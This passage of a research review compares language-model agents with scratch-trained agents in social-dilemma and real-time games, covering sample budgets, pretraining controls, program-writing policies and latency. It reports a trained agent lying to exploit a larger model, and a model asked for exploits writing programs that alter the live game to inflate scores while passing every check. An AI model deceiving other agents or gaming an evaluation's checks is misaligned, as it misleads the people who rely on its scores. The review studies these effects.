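| Records in the prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Imitating the recorded attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% (PPO) | 29.9 (GRPO) |

Each sample here is a complete attempt rather than a single step. PPO used 504.9 attempts per software task, 9.6 times as many as distillation, which therefore used about 53. On the games, GRPO used 448 attempts per game and distillation 7.8, a ratio of 57.2. GRPO's best score came after 240 attempts, and counting only those would reduce the ratio to about 31. Neither reinforcement learner reached the distilled model's score, so these ratios don't measure how many attempts it would take to match that score.

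The choice of software tasks favours learning from records. The researchers kept a task's history only if it ended in a successful repair after at least one failure, so the teacher had a working solution to each task on which they later scored the student. On 494 other software tasks, distillation raised the success rate only from 4.6% to 8.8%. Distillation also used more computation in place of more samples. For the best result on the software tasks, the teacher had to generate about 172 million tokens, 2.79 times as many as the original records contained.

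Both reinforcement-learning baselines train pretrained language models, and the study has no agent trained from scratch. Its ratios therefore compare ways of teaching a language model, and don't measure the advantage of language models over IPPO or MAPPO. They do suggest that pretraining alone doesn't make a learner efficient, since PPO gained only about 12 percentage points from about 505 attempts per task. When a language model with notes learns faster than a small network trained with IPPO, much of the difference may come from how it learns.

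Pretraining can even slow learning down. Gou and colleagues built a game in which the agent presses three coloured buttons in turn, and only one of the 18 possible sequences earns a reward. When the language model already favoured that sequence, GRPO raised the model's success rate from 60% to 100% in eight updates. When the model didn't favour it, groups of 256 attempts never included it. Every attempt then had the same reward as the group average, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. An agent that remembered its failures and never repeated one would need at most 18 attempts. A new network that chose buttons at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the right sequence in 256 attempts.

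### Equal episodes and unequal training time

Two agents can learn from the same number of episodes but take different amounts of time. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the language model Qwen3-4B. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made 24 independent attempts at each task between updates. Under meta-reinforcement learning, it made eight series of up to three attempts and wrote a reflection after each failure. Rewards from later attempts also counted towards earlier ones, so early exploration was rewarded when it led to later success.

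Training used at most 24 attempts per update in both cases, but meta-reinforcement learning took about twice as long. Independent attempts can run in parallel, whereas attempts in a series must run one after another. The table shows success rates for the strongest ordinary method and for meta-reinforcement learning.

| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Meta, one attempt | Ordinary, up to three | Meta, up to three |
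|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Ordinary training is better on two of the three tasks when agents get one attempt, but meta-reinforcement learning is better on all three when they get three attempts. An equal-experience comparison therefore has to fix how much an agent is allowed to learn during scoring as well as during training.

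Training also changed which records were most useful. Trained models that kept only their reflections did better on all three tasks than those that also kept complete histories, by 6.1 points in MineSweeper. In *Learn2Play Bench*, which did not train models to write useful lessons, Kimi K3 did better with complete histories.

The two training methods in Jiang and colleagues' study start from the same pretrained model, so the study doesn't test training from scratch either. But small networks with a memory can also learn to adapt from one episode to the next, as Jiang and colleagues note when discussing earlier research. Such a network would be a fairer comparison for a language model that keeps notes than an ordinary IPPO agent, which treats each episode as separate.

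*Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (Duong, Yang and Zhang, 2025) does train small networks, and it uses the language model only to collect their first data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played the first ten episodes of each of six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A small reinforcement learner trained on those episodes and then continued by itself. The comparison learner played every episode itself. Both had the same total number of episodes, between 150 and 300 depending on the task.

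The head start reduced the data needed to learn the best policy by a factor of two to ten, even though the language model often played far from perfectly. Ten episodes of random play, or of an untrained reinforcement learner's own play, didn't give the same benefit. Duong and colleagues attribute the gain to the language model reaching situations that a good player would reach. If so, a language model can pass on some of its advantage through a few thousand recorded steps, and it doesn't need to run after the tenth episode. However, these are single-player tasks with frequent rewards. In Clean Up, a language model's first episodes would help only if they included enough cleaning for apples to grow, and even then a learner rewarded for its own apples might stop cleaning.

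### Changing only the starting weights

The cleanest way to measure what pretraining adds is to train the same network twice with the same learning rule and samples, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. The two copies in this same-network control also use the same amount of compute during this training, so any difference in score comes from the starting weights.

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this design. Their agents move around a room and follow instructions such as fetching an object or unlocking a door. They used PPO to train Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, in the game.

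| Agent | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Flan-T5 | Text | 0.8 after 250,000 steps |
| Flan-T5 with mostly random weights | Text | Below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps |
| DRRN, a scratch-trained network with about 1 million parameters | Text | Below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps |
| Scratch-trained PPO agent | Symbols | Almost 0.4 after 1.5 million steps |

The control is imperfect because the mostly random version kept the pretrained layer that turns words into numbers, which may have helped it. It also chose actions through a new output layer, while the pretrained version rated each action by the probability it gave to the action's words. The researchers added the new layer because the random version failed when it rated actions by probability. Still, the gap is so large that pretraining very probably accounts for most of it.

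Other studies have run the control on recorded play, which guarantees that both copies train on identical data. For the dungeon game NetHack, *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that resetting the weights before training lowered the average score by 36%, so the pretrained agent scored about 1.56 times as much. Pretraining therefore helped about as much as doubling the number of training samples, which multiplied the pretrained agent's score by 1.47. This advantage is much smaller than in Carta and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because recorded play already shows the learner what to do.

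The size of the advantage from pretraining also depends on which tasks are used for testing. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), a network without pretrained weights did well on tasks like those it had trained on, but its success rate on new kinds of task was 11.2% lower than the pretrained network's. An experiment that tests agents only on the maps they trained on could miss this difference.

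Pretraining on text can help even when the task contains no text. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) compared a network that started from GPT-2's weights with one that started from random weights, training both on recorded robot movements. When the networks saw only the current step, the pretrained one learned to control a simulated hopping robot and the randomly initialized one failed.

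The control can also reveal gains that don't come from pretraining. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a pretrained network clearly outperformed a copy with random initial weights. But the copy still outperformed the Decision Transformer, a smaller, standard model for learning from recorded play. Part of the improvement over the Decision Transformer therefore came from the larger network and the way the researchers trained it.

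### Why a large random network is a poor opponent

The randomly initialized copy of Flan-T5 in Carta and colleagues' experiment doesn't fairly represent training from scratch. It had to learn to read English and to find its way around a room from the same occasional reward, which they call counterproductive. The PPO agent that received symbols didn't have to learn to read, and it succeeded about twice as often. The copy's size doesn't fully explain the gap, because the much smaller DRRN also read text and did just as badly. An agent trained from scratch needs suitable observations as well as a suitable network.

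A small network can also beat a pretrained one. Carta and colleagues describe an earlier result from ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, in which a small network trained by reinforcement learning outperformed language models trained on expert recordings.

The same-network control would take a lot of compute in a large game like Clean Up. Based on the earlier figures, a 27-billion-parameter model that read 4,000 tokens per decision and trained with the SocialJax settings would need about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the estimate for pretraining Gemma 3 27B. A smaller language model and a shorter run would be more practical.

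Comparing the pretrained model with its random copy shows what pretraining adds. To test whether language models learn a game faster than agents trained from scratch, an experimenter should compare them with a well-tuned small network that receives its usual observations. If the experiment includes all three agents, readers won't mistake the random copy's poor performance for evidence that training from scratch doesn't work.

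### Learning in social dilemmas

The nearest published case in social dilemmas is by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The prompt calls the actions A and B and doesn't name the game.
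- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. If their claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each before making their claims.

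In the third game, greed reduces the players' combined score. If both players claim every coin, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per player. If they tell the truth and give all ten coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. Since the winning hand changes from round to round, both players gain from this over time.

The researchers first used a multi-agent form of GRPO, in which each model plays against itself and learns from its own reward. The method runs several games with the same random events and compares each game's return with the average of the others. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started out more cooperative but lost that cooperation during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then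 claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that other researchers had developed for small networks. It changes the credit that the first player's action receives in round $t$ to

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

Here $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ measure how much better than average the two players did from that round onwards, $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. Training reinforces actions that help the other player if the first player has been doing well (a positive sum), and actions that hurt the other player if the first has been doing badly (a negative sum). The result resembles tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Training requires the other player's rewards, but the finished agent doesn't see them.

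The table gives the average reward per round when Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained this way play one another. The Prisoner's Dilemma figure comes from three training runs and the others from eight.

| Game | Both players greedy | Advantage Alignment | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 ± 17.5 | About 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 50 |

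With $\beta$ set to zero, every run returned to greedy play. Agents rewarded for the pair's total cooperated even better in Trust-and-Split, scoring 49.9, but earned only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost to greedy opponents by much less, earning 26.2 while the opponents earned 30.0. The method isn't fully reliable, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, failed.

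Experience in the game could also outweigh a model's size. In Trust-and-Split, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent learned to exploit a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, by training against a fixed copy set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and the larger model accepted the lie. When the fixed opponent was instead an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found that cooperating earned the highest reward.

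Piche and colleagues describe the drift towards greed as the same effect that earlier researchers had found in small networks. They didn't train any small networks themselves, and instead cite two studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by Sandholm and Crites (1996) and Foerster and colleagues (2018). The comparison therefore supports the claim that both kinds of agent end up behaving similarly in that game, but it doesn't show which learns faster. It also provides little evidence about small networks in Trust-and-Split, which Piche and colleagues designed for agents that communicate in language.

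The results show why an equal-experience comparison needs scores from the whole of training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a language model may look more cooperative than an agent trained from scratch before either has trained on the game, and no different once both have learned to defect. Adding a small network to this game and to Split No-Comm would take little compute, since the observations are short lists of numbers. In Trust-and-Split, both kinds of agent could use the same three signals, one for each hand, instead of free messages.

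## What changes when the language model writes or guides the policy instead of playing?

Most of the language-model agents described so far query the model throughout the game, so the compute they use grows with every move. A developer can instead run the model before play begins, or once per episode, and have a policy that needs less compute choose the moves.

The 27-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation uses 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read a 4,000-token prompt. In a Clean Up episode with seven agents and 1,000 steps, querying it for every agent at every step takes 7,000 queries. Querying it once per episode instead adds only about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to each decision, and a model that finishes its work before play adds nothing. The usual contrast between low training compute and high inference compute then disappears, because both approaches do most of their computation in advance. Even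 with one query per episode, however, the language model's share of each decision is about 3,000 times the ten million FLOP assumed for a pass through a small network.

### Programs that play social dilemmas

In policy synthesis, a language model writes a program that then plays the game without further calls to the model. Gallego (2026), in *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ten-player games. One was a version of Clean Up in which each use of the cleaning beam costs a point. The other was Gathering, where apples grow back 25 steps after someone eats them, and players can use a beam to remove rivals for a while. The procedure has four steps:

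1. The model reads a description of the game and writes a Python function. The function takes the state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's action.
2. A checker rejects forbidden operations, such as opening files, and runs the program for 50 steps to catch errors. If the program fails, the model sees the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all.
3. All ten agents run the program in five games of 1,000 steps.
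4. The model gets back its code and the results, and writes a new version.

The model revises its first program three times. In one condition it receives only the average reward per agent. In the other it also receives four social measures: efficiency, equality, how late in the game rewards arrive, and how many agents are still in play rather than removed by a beam. The table gives efficiency, the team's total reward divided by the number of steps, averaged over three runs.

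| Policy | Gathering | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, first program | 1.85 | −1.01 |
| Claude, revised using reward only | 3.47 | 1.14 |
| Claude, revised using reward and social measures | 3.53 | 1.37 |
| Gemini, first program | 3.71 | 0.45 |
| Gemini, revised using reward only | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| Gemini, revised using reward and social measures | 4.59 | 2.75 |
| Q-learner | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Hand-coded apple collector | 1.29 | 0.10 |

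Gathering has about 120 places where apples grow, so it can supply at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's revised programs came close to that limit. One of the best programs assigned each apple to the agent with the shortest walk to it and never fired the beam. A strong Clean Up program raised the number of cleaners from zero to seven as pollution increased, and always chose the lowest-numbered agents to clean.

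### How fair was the comparison?

Gallego concludes that policy synthesis dominates traditional methods, but the two sides in the experiment had very different resources. The traditional learner was tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every combination of situation and action.

| | Q-learner | Written program |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps learned from | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |
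| Form of that experience | 10 million agent transitions | One to five averages after each round |
| View of the game | Seven or eight hand-made features | The whole map, including every agent, apple and piece of waste |
| Head start | The features and a shaped reward | Written rules, path-finding functions and a working program |

The Q-learner's total comes from 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the language model's comes from three rounds of five games. Another five games only score the finished program, so they don't count as experience, and the brief test runs add at most 600 steps. The language model learned from about 67 times fewer steps. With reward-only feedback, it received just three numbers about how well its programs had played, so most of its skill must have come from pretraining and the prompt.

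The prompt includes a working example that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans or fires. The hand-coded collector in the results uses the same strategy and beat the Q-learner in both games, so a model could have beaten the Q-learner by returning the example unchanged. Claude's first Clean Up programs did worse on average than this example.

More training might not have helped the Q-learner much. Its Clean Up table has 11,664 situations and nine actions, or about 105,000 entries, so ten million transitions average 95 updates per entry. Its features are more likely to have limited it. All ten agents share one table, and the listed features don't include an agent's number, so agents in the same situation learn to prefer the same action. The written programs receive that number, so they can assign agents 0 to 2 to clean while the rest harvest.

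The shaped reward may also have given too little weight to other agents' rewards. It adds a cleaning bonus to half of an agent's own reward and half of the team average, so another agent's apple counts about a tenth as much as the agent's own. In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up, the IPPO teams that scored 1,780 points per 1,000-step game were trained with rewards that counted a teammate's reward half as much as an agent's own. That score isn't comparable with Gemini's 2,750, because the number of players, the map and the penalty for cleaning differ, but it shows that the Q-learner's failure isn't typical of agents trained from scratch.

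The result supports the narrower claim that a strong language model with full information about the game can use a little feedback to write a well-coordinated program. It doesn't test the paper's further claim that reinforcement learning would need millions of episodes to find such a strategy, because the Q-learner had only a thousand episodes and Gallego trained no deep network.

The most useful addition would be a MAPPO or IPPO agent that receives the full state, its own number and the output of the path-finding functions, and trains on the team's reward for a normal number of steps. Equal information may matter. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025) re-examined four papers in which programs had coped with unfamiliar situations better than neural networks. They found that simpler networks could do as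 well as the programs when given the same kind of sparse observations, and that rewards that allowed more cautious behaviour also helped. A better hand-coded opponent would be useful too, since one that never cleans is weak evidence of what a human programmer could do in Clean Up.

Gallego matched computation in only one comparison, with GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt instead of the program. Both methods used Gemini, three rounds of revision and five games per candidate. GEPA scored 3.45 in Gathering and 0.77 in Clean Up. Because GEPA received only the reward as feedback, the fairest comparison is with the program-writing method given reward-only feedback, which scored 4.58 and 1.79. The paper's headline ratio of 3.6 for Clean Up uses the version that also received the social measures.

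Giving programs the full state also lets them cheat, because each program receives the live game and the checker can't distinguish code that reads the state from code that changes it. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it wrote five that passed every check. One made apples appear at every step and raised efficiency in Clean Up to 5.99, higher than any of the programs without exploits. Models might not write exploits without being asked, but experimenters can rule out this kind of cheating by giving each program a read-only copy of the game.

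### One program for everyone

A more basic limitation is that the same program controls all ten agents. If it lets one agent free-ride, it must assign another to clean, and the objective in the prompt is the highest reward per agent, which gives the model no reason to favour one agent over the rest. Gallego acknowledges in a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), that this turns the dilemma into a joint scheduling problem. The programs' cooperation is therefore no evidence that language models would cooperate if each controlled a single player. A learner rewarded for the team's total is a closer match to these programs than one rewarded only for its own apples.

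The follow-up also shows how unequal the resulting schedules can be. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the prompt, the helper functions, the feedback and the number of rounds, and kept the changes that raised the score. When the goal was efficiency, Gemini's Clean Up programs reached 3.20, but the worst-off agent lost 211 points on average. No self-interested agent would agree to run such a program. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, the programs made agents take turns at cleaning, and the worst-off agent earned 290 points while efficiency fell only to 3.16.

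Before making these changes, Gallego reran the original setup. In Clean Up, Gemini averaged 1.93, down from 2.75 in the first paper, and Claude averaged 0.86, down from 1.37. The earlier averages came from only three runs, with Gemini's scores ranging from 1.44 to 3.49, so much of the gap may be due to luck.

The automated researcher lets us count experience that usually goes unrecorded when people tune a prompt. Across 12 runs, it tried about eight setups per run, with five to twelve games per program, or perhaps 100,000 to 400,000 environment steps per run. That is less than the Q-learner's million. The final scores are somewhat inflated because the researcher chose its changes using the same random seeds used for scoring. However, the average over all the programs it generated with each setup also rose, reaching about 2.5 to 3.0 for efficiency in Clean Up. GEPA, with a similar number of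 games, reached only 1.34 with Gemini and 1.04 with Claude.

### Dividing the work with a faster controller

A written program replaces the language model entirely during play. Other designs keep the model but give the quick decisions to something else. An early example is the Overcooked agent in Liu, Yu and colleagues' *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2024). In this version of the cooking game, players make about three moves per second. The agent has three parts:

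- GPT-3.5 interprets what the human partner asks for, checks whether the agent has done it, and writes chat messages.
- A compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters chooses among 21 high-level actions, such as chopping lettuce or serving a soup.
- Hand-written scripts find a route and make the individual moves.

Sixty volunteers, 15 on each of four kitchen maps, played with the full agent and with versions that lacked one of the language models.

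| Agent | Delay before a high-level action | Delay per move | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and scripts | 4.16 s | 0.61 s | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 2 and scripts | 2.30 s | 0.28 s | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| All three parts | 1.07 s | 0.08 s | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

The last four columns are average game scores. In a separate test without volunteers, a version that had Llama 2 choose every move took 0.71 seconds per move and failed to complete basic tasks. The scripts therefore supplied much of the agent's competence, as did the designers, who assigned a value to each high-level action to steer Llama 2 away from poor choices. Liu and colleagues didn't test an agent trained from scratch, but they suggest using reinforcement learning to train a replacement for the scripts.

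*Hypothetical Minds* divides the work in much the same way between GPT-4 and a pathfinding routine. In live games, some newer agents use a slow model to write guidance for a fast one. Other recent hybrids combine a language model with reinforcement learners and call the language model much less often.

In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026) query a small language model at the start of each episode. The model receives a sentence or so about what each agent sees and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely each pair of agents should coordinate. A neural network uses these numbers to blend the agents' observations. The agents then learn with QMIX, which combines their separate value estimates into one for the team.

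After two million training steps, the method had the highest average score in three of four simple movement tasks. In the fourth it came third, behind plain QMIX and a method with a fixed coordination graph. The largest gain was in a task with an adversary, where it scored 62.9, compared with 38.8 for the next best method. These results use Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of the five language models tested. With the 0.5-billion-parameter version, the agents did worse than every baseline in two tasks, so poor advice from a language model can lower agents' scores below what they would get without it.

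The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the advice, because its agents act on a blend of their teammates' observations, which plain QMIX agents never receive. Running the same network with equal weights for every pair of agents would show how much the language model adds, without querying it.

Gupta and colleagues describe the overhead of these queries as small but don't say how many they made. If episodes lasted 25 steps, a common length for these tasks, training needed 80,000 queries. At 500 tokens each, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is very probably far more than the learners used, since their network layers have only 64 units. Even one query per episode therefore adds significant compute when training consists of many short episodes.

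Consulting the model only before training avoids that expense. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 writes a program that determines what information agents send their teammates. The method, LMAC, then tests how well a separate network can reconstruct the state of the game from each agent's observations and messages. The language model revises the program twice, first to add missing information and then to help the agents that still have too little. The agents then train with QMIX, using the program's messages without further calls to the model.

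In one StarCraft II task, a scout can see an enemy that its ten teammates have to attack together. The language model's first program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, which was of little use to teammates that didn't know where the scout was. The first revision added clues to the scout's position, and the second added a fixed reference point and labels for the teammates in view. With these messages, the team won 96.2% of games. When Bae and colleagues replaced only the messages, using those from an existing communication method called SMS, the team won 59.0%. On another map the figures were 75.2% and 23.5%, so the language model's design accounts for much of the improvement.

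Designing the messages took 70,400 tokens, about $0.23 and 1.75 minutes of model time per run. The same money would pay for about eight actions by Mosquera and colleagues' language-model agents, at roughly 3 cents each. Training took much longer. The networks that test the messages trained for 27 minutes, and two million steps of reinforcement learning took 7 hours 56 minutes on one map and 8 hours 47 minutes on the other, compared with 4 hours 12 minutes and 5 hours 42 minutes for plain QMIX.

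LMAC also used 5,000 recorded games to evaluate its messages. If each game lasted 50 steps, they would add 250,000 steps to the two million, and a comparison at equal sample budgets should count these steps. Recordings of random play worked almost as well, so the games don't have to come from skilled players.

### Adding hybrids to the cost equation

The earlier equation works for hybrids if the cost of each decision has two parts:

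$$\text{total cost} = \frac{P}{K} + A + T\left(c_0 + \frac{q}{m}\right)$$

As before, $P/K$ is the model's share of pretraining, $A$ is the compute used to adapt the agent, and $T$ is the number of decisions. The new terms are $c_0$, the compute the fast controller uses per decision; $q$, the compute used by one query to the language model; and $m$, the number of decisions each query serves. $A$ has to include every query made during development or training, as well as any reinforcement learning.

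| Design | Goes into $A$ | Added to each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses every move | Prompt development | $q$ |
| Overcooked agent | Prompts and scripts | $q/m$ for each of two models |
| One query per episode | Reinforcement learning, plus one query for every training episode | $q/m$, with $m$ equal to all the decisions in an episode |
| LMAC | 70,400 tokens, tests of the messages and reinforcement learning | Nothing |
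| Written program | A few queries and the test games | Nothing |

For a written program, this can reverse the usual break-even calculation. Suppose the model writes four versions and processes 30,000 tokens for each, a plausible amount when it reasons at length. The total is 120,000 tokens, as many as a playing agent would read in 30 decisions, whatever the model's size. A model with 27 billion parameters would use 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to process them, compared with the earlier estimate of 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for training a Clean Up network. Writing the program would take more compute than training the network only if the model had more than 600 billion active parameters.

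The program also takes little compute to run. Finding routes on Gathering's 38-by-16 map takes thousands of simple operations, compared with the ten million assumed for a network. If the comparison excludes pretraining, the program uses less total compute from the first decision onward. Counting a share of pretraining in proportion to tokens hardly changes this result, because 120,000 tokens account for a very small share. If all of Gemma 3 27B's pretraining is counted against this one program, the program uses less total compute only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ decisions. These figures compare only compute, since nobody has shown that a written program and a well-trained network reach the same score in the same version of Clean Up.

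On the two maps, a step of LMAC training took 1.9 and 1.5 times as long as a step of plain QMIX. LMAC therefore saves computing time during training only if it reaches a given win rate in fewer than about 53% of QMIX's steps on the first map and 65% on the second.

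## What happens to the ranking when the game does not wait?

The cost equation includes computation but not time, and time did not affect most of the language-model scores described so far. OpenSocialJax, for example, queries every agent at every step, so its river and orchard do not change until all the replies are in. In a game that keeps running, hazards approach and other players move while the model is generating its reply.

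Small policy networks choose actions so quickly that they lose almost nothing when the game does not wait. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, timed four kinds of network that play cooperative games. A network that imitates recorded play took 0.54 milliseconds to choose an action. Two networks trained by reinforcement learning with varied partners took 1.73 and 1.77 milliseconds. CooT, a transformer that reads the last five games with its current partner, took 2.41 milliseconds. These times exclude running the game. A language model that takes 19 seconds per reply, like one described below, is about 10,000 times slower.

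### Three clocks

An experimenter can run the game's clock in three ways:

- With a paused clock, the game freezes while the agent decides and continues when the action arrives. Thinking costs no game time.
- With a live clock, the game keeps running, and the action takes effect in whatever situation has developed by then.
- With simulated delay, the game freezes while the model works, then runs on for as long as the model spent thinking, and only then applies the action.

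*System1-Arena* (2026) observes that most benchmarks for web agents, text games, coding and reinforcement learning pause while the model decides. It adds a mode that feeds each model's measured latency into the game.

A game with a live clock also needs a rule for what the agent does while its reply is pending. *ROAR*, a multiplayer shooter (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), inserts a default action whenever an agent has no new one ready. Other games let the last action continue. The choice can affect the score, because a character that keeps running may hit an enemy it would have avoided by standing still.

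### How a good move becomes a bad one

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, separate two delays. Suppose the agent observes the game at time $t^o$, its reply arrives at $t^r$, and the action takes effect at $t^a$. Then

$$\text{response latency} = t^r - t^o, \qquad \text{action age} = t^a - t^o.$$

Action age is the longer of the two delays when a reply has to wait for the next tick of the game. It is also the one that affects the outcome, because the action has to suit the situation at $t^a$.

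In one of their examples, from Snake, the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. At tick 201, turning left is safe, and the model chooses it. Its reply takes 824 milliseconds, and the snake has moved down one square by the time it arrives. The turn takes effect on the next move, and at tick 203 the snake runs into a piece of decoy food, which kills it. If the model's observation came at the start of tick 201, it was about 1.33 seconds old by then, half a second more than the response latency. With a paused clock, the same choice would have been correct.

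### A reversal in six games

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six games. The games are Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple, River and Bird. In Temple, the player dodges obstacles on a running track. In River, the player steers and shoots along a river, and in Bird, the player flaps a bird through gaps between pipes. For each game, ten tasks are for developing an agent, ten for choosing between versions of it, and ten for the final test.

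Agents read a text description of the game and pick from a list of legal actions. While an agent's reply is pending, its last action continues. The score is the agent's furthest progress as a percentage of a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake, so an early death doesn't erase the progress made before it.

The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol and Jev. GPT-6.1-sol is a reasoning model that takes 18.97 seconds per reply on average. Jev is a decision model, which rates the options it is given instead of writing text, and takes 0.52 seconds. Each played the ten test tasks of every game with the clock paused and at 1, 1.5 and 2 times normal speed.

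| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live | Median reply, GPT-6.1-sol | Median reply, Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 | 25.1 s | 1.02 s |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 | 14.0 s | 0.33 s |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 31.1 s | 0.26 s |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 10.1 s | 0.43 s |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 | 9.3 s | 0.35 s |
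| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 5.5 s | 0.37 s |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 | | |

With the clock paused, GPT-6.1-sol wins every game except River. At normal speed it loses every game, averaging 1.51 against Jev's 13.51. In Snake, the snake moves 21 squares during a typical reply, and the model ate about one piece of food in ten games. It also costs more, at $0.51 per task against Jev's $0.011. The two models read a similar amount of text per task, so nearly all of the difference comes from the price per token.

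GPT-6.1-sol's average was already so low at normal speed that it barely changed at higher speeds, staying at about 1.5. In Temple it scored 0.63 at all three running speeds. A much faster but weak model, mini-Jev, scored the same at normal speed, so 0.63 may be roughly what an agent gets when none of its actions help. Jev's average fell to 10.9 at one and a half times normal speed and 6.6 at double speed. Testing slower speeds would have been more informative about the ranking, because GPT-6.1-sol must overtake Jev somewhere between normal speed and a full pause.

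Bird is the only game where pausing didn't help Jev. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because an agent in Bird chooses a whole schedule of flaps at once, which continues until its next reply. They didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, a harness that accepts plans instead of single moves can prevent some of the harm that delay does to a slow agent's play.

### Speed alone does not win

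None of the 13 models in the live test averaged more than 16.62, and the fastest models did not have the highest averages. The table lists nine of the 13 models in order of speed.

| Model | Average response latency | Average live score |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 s | 12.22 |
| Clef-flash 9B | 0.31 s | 7.66 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| Clef 27B | 0.65 s | 16.34 |
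| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

The first six are decision models and the last three write text. The two StartLux models are useful to compare because they belong to the same family and both ran on a single local chip, without a network in between. The larger one has the higher average, but the smaller one did better in four of the six games. In Snake, the larger model typically took 0.86 seconds to reply, longer than a tick, and scored 2.35. The smaller model replied in 0.24 seconds and scored 21.53. In Tetris and Temple, where the larger model replied in under half a second, it scored far more than the smaller one.

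Replying within a tick did not guarantee a high score either. In Snake, Clef-flash 9B took 0.30 seconds and scored 0.24, while a larger model from the same family took 0.58 seconds, still within the tick, and scored 22.71.

All of these models are pretrained, so the reversal is between a slow language model and faster pretrained ones. Pan and colleagues didn't include an agent trained from scratch. Such an agent can choose an action in about two milliseconds, so in any of these games it should score about the same whether or not the game pauses for it. A language model that narrowly beats it when the game pauses would therefore probably lose to it at normal speed.

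### A slow teacher and a fast player

Pan and colleagues then looked for a way to use the slow model's judgement without waiting for it. In their method, GPT-6.1-sol improves Jev's instructions between games. Jev's weights don't change, and it plays without help.

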